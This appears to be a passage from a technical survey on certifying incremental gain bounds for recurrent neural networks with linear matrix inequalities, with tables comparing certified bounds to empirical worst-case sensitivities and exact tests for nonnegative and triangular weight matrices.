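In 2020, Revay and colleagues compared their guaranteed bounds with the results of such a search. They simulated a row of four masses connected by springs and dampers and trained models to predict the position of the last mass from the force on the first. The springs were piecewise linear, the measurements were noisy, and every model had a 10-dimensional state. The guaranteed bounds were close to the largest sensitivities the search found, especially for the networks trained to have a gain of at most 3. An LSTM predicted about as well as their contracting network without a prescribed gain, but was much more sensitive.

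A year later, Revay and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale with recurrent equilibrium networks of about 118,000 parameters, trained on the F-16 vibration data. They report two versions, one with loops between neurons within a time step and one without:

| Bound set in training | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain found, no loops | 8.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 44.9 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
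| Largest gain found, with loops | 9.1 | 17.1 | 36.0 | 44.6 | 57.9 | 85.3 |
| Test error, no loops | 30.0% | 25.7% | 20.1% | 18.5% | 17.2% | 16.2% |
| Test error, with loops | 30.3% | 26.8% | 21.8% | 19.9% | 19.3% | 16.8% |

For prescribed bounds up to 40, the guaranteed gain is at most 17% above the observed one. For a bound of 100, it is 65% to 73% above. Networks trained without a prescribed bound reached only 91 and 85, so a limit of 100 may hardly have affected training, and the larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that the LMI becomes looser. The table compares the gain found by the search with the bound set in advance, which can be higher than the smallest bound the semidefinite program would return for the final weights.

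These results are weak evidence of how loose the bounds are for networks trained without constraints. Training under an LMI allows only networks that the LMI can certify, and if a lower gain limit reduces accuracy, training tends to push the gain up to the limit. Both effects narrow the gap between the bound and the true gain. The water-tank networks of Hamelbeck and Schiffer, with gaps of 1% to 30%, were also trained under a constraint, which required the norm of W to be below 1.

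Ordinary training does not guarantee a bound on the incremental gain. Manchester and colleagues point out that a standard recurrent network with sigmoid activations always has bounded states, but nearby trajectories can still separate rapidly and behave chaotically within those bounds. On the F-16 data, Revay and colleagues found that a small adversarial perturbation changed the outputs of the ordinary recurrent network and the LSTM by factors of 980 and 290. They report no upper bounds for either model. The LMI framework does not cover the LSTM. The recurrent network had 340 neurons, so its storage matrix would have 57,970 independent entries, and it is unclear whether any finite bound exists.

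In 2026, Wang and colleagues analysed a feedback loop with a spacecraft docking controller containing a tanh network with biases, which they trained by supervised learning. The full LMI gave a bound of 1.15 for the loop. However, the network only adds a correction to a conventional linear controller designed to stabilise the spacecraft, so this is an easier case than a recurrent network that has to supply its own stability.

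Wang and colleagues compare upper bounds only with one another, which is enough to show that some are loose. For a loop with a 20-layer network, the full LMI gave a bound of 6.48, while methods that summarise the network by a single Lipschitz constant gave bounds between 7.40 and 10.75. Since 6.48 is a valid upper bound, those methods overestimate the gain by at least 14% to 66%, depending on the method. The comparison does not show how far 6.48 is above the true gain.

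### Networks for which simple tests are exact

For some networks an infeasible LMI has a definite meaning. The single neuron x⁺ = φ(ax + bu) is one, since the program finds its exact gain for ReLU and tanh and fails only if |a| ≥ 1. The eigenvalues of W settle whether a bound exists for three larger classes of the basic network:

- W is symmetric. Its norm then equals its largest eigenvalue in magnitude, and P = Λ = I works whenever that is below 1.
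- W is triangular, so that no neuron influences itself through others. A diagonal P with sufficiently unequal entries works if every diagonal entry of W is below 1 in magnitude.
- W has no negative entries. A diagonal P works if all eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude.

If an eigenvalue has magnitude greater than 1, the linear activation φ(v) = v already makes differences grow. A tanh network without biases behaves the same way near zero, so it has no finite gain if the inputs can excite the growing differences and the output depends on them.

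If U and W_y have no negative entries either, the gain itself has a formula. It is the norm of the matrix

```
W_y (I − W)⁻¹ U
```

which describes the response of the linear network to a constant input. The absolute differences in the actual network can never exceed those in the linear one, so this is an upper bound. A tanh network without biases attains it near zero, and a ReLU network attains it when a large positive input can switch on all the neurons. The LMI returns the same value, because linear systems with nonnegative matrices always have a diagonal storage matrix that proves their gain.

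The result of Drummond and colleagues on incremental stability applies to externally positive loops, whose internal states may become negative as long as nonnegative inputs to the linear part still produce nonnegative outputs. They work in continuous time and note that discrete-time versions hold too. For one activation with slopes between −δ and δ, the discrete-time argument is short. Let z be the activation's argument, g_k the response of z to an activation output k steps earlier, and h_k its response to an external input k steps earlier. Then

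```
|Δz_t| ≤ δ Σ_k g_k |Δz_{t−k}| + Σ_k h_k |Δu_{t−k}|
```

if the initial states agree. Write G and H for the sums of all the g_k and all the h_k. Taking norms gives

```
‖Δz‖_T ≤ H / (1 − δG) · ‖Δu‖_T
```

provided that δG < 1. With φ(z) = δz, a constant input approaches this ratio over a long run, so no smaller bound can hold for the whole slope class. Positivity matters because it prevents the responses from cancelling. With mixed signs, one would have to add up absolute values, and a constant input would no longer attain the result.

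With several activations, the condition δG < 1 becomes an eigenvalue test on a small matrix whose size depends on the number of activation arguments, not the number of states. Drummond and colleagues show that the test passes exactly when the loop is stable under every linear gain within the slope limits, so if it fails, some linear activation destabilises the loop. In general, stability under every such gain does not guarantee stability under nonlinear activations with the same slope limits. Some discrete-time systems with only two states are counterexamples to Kalman's 1957 conjecture that it does.

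To compare the eigenvalue test with LMIs, Drummond and colleagues computed the largest slope limit δ for which each method could prove incremental stability in two loops with two activations:

| States | Eigenvalue test | Circle criterion LMI | Small-gain LMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 (0.006 s) | 1.40 (4.27 s) | 1.21 (0.88 s) |
| 34 | 1.87 (0.006 s) | 1.87 (2,567 s) | 1.44 (492 s) |

The circle criterion LMI, like the incremental gain program, has one multiplier per activation. It reached the exact limit in both loops. The small-gain LMI, which describes all the activations by a single norm, fell 14% and 23% short of that limit.
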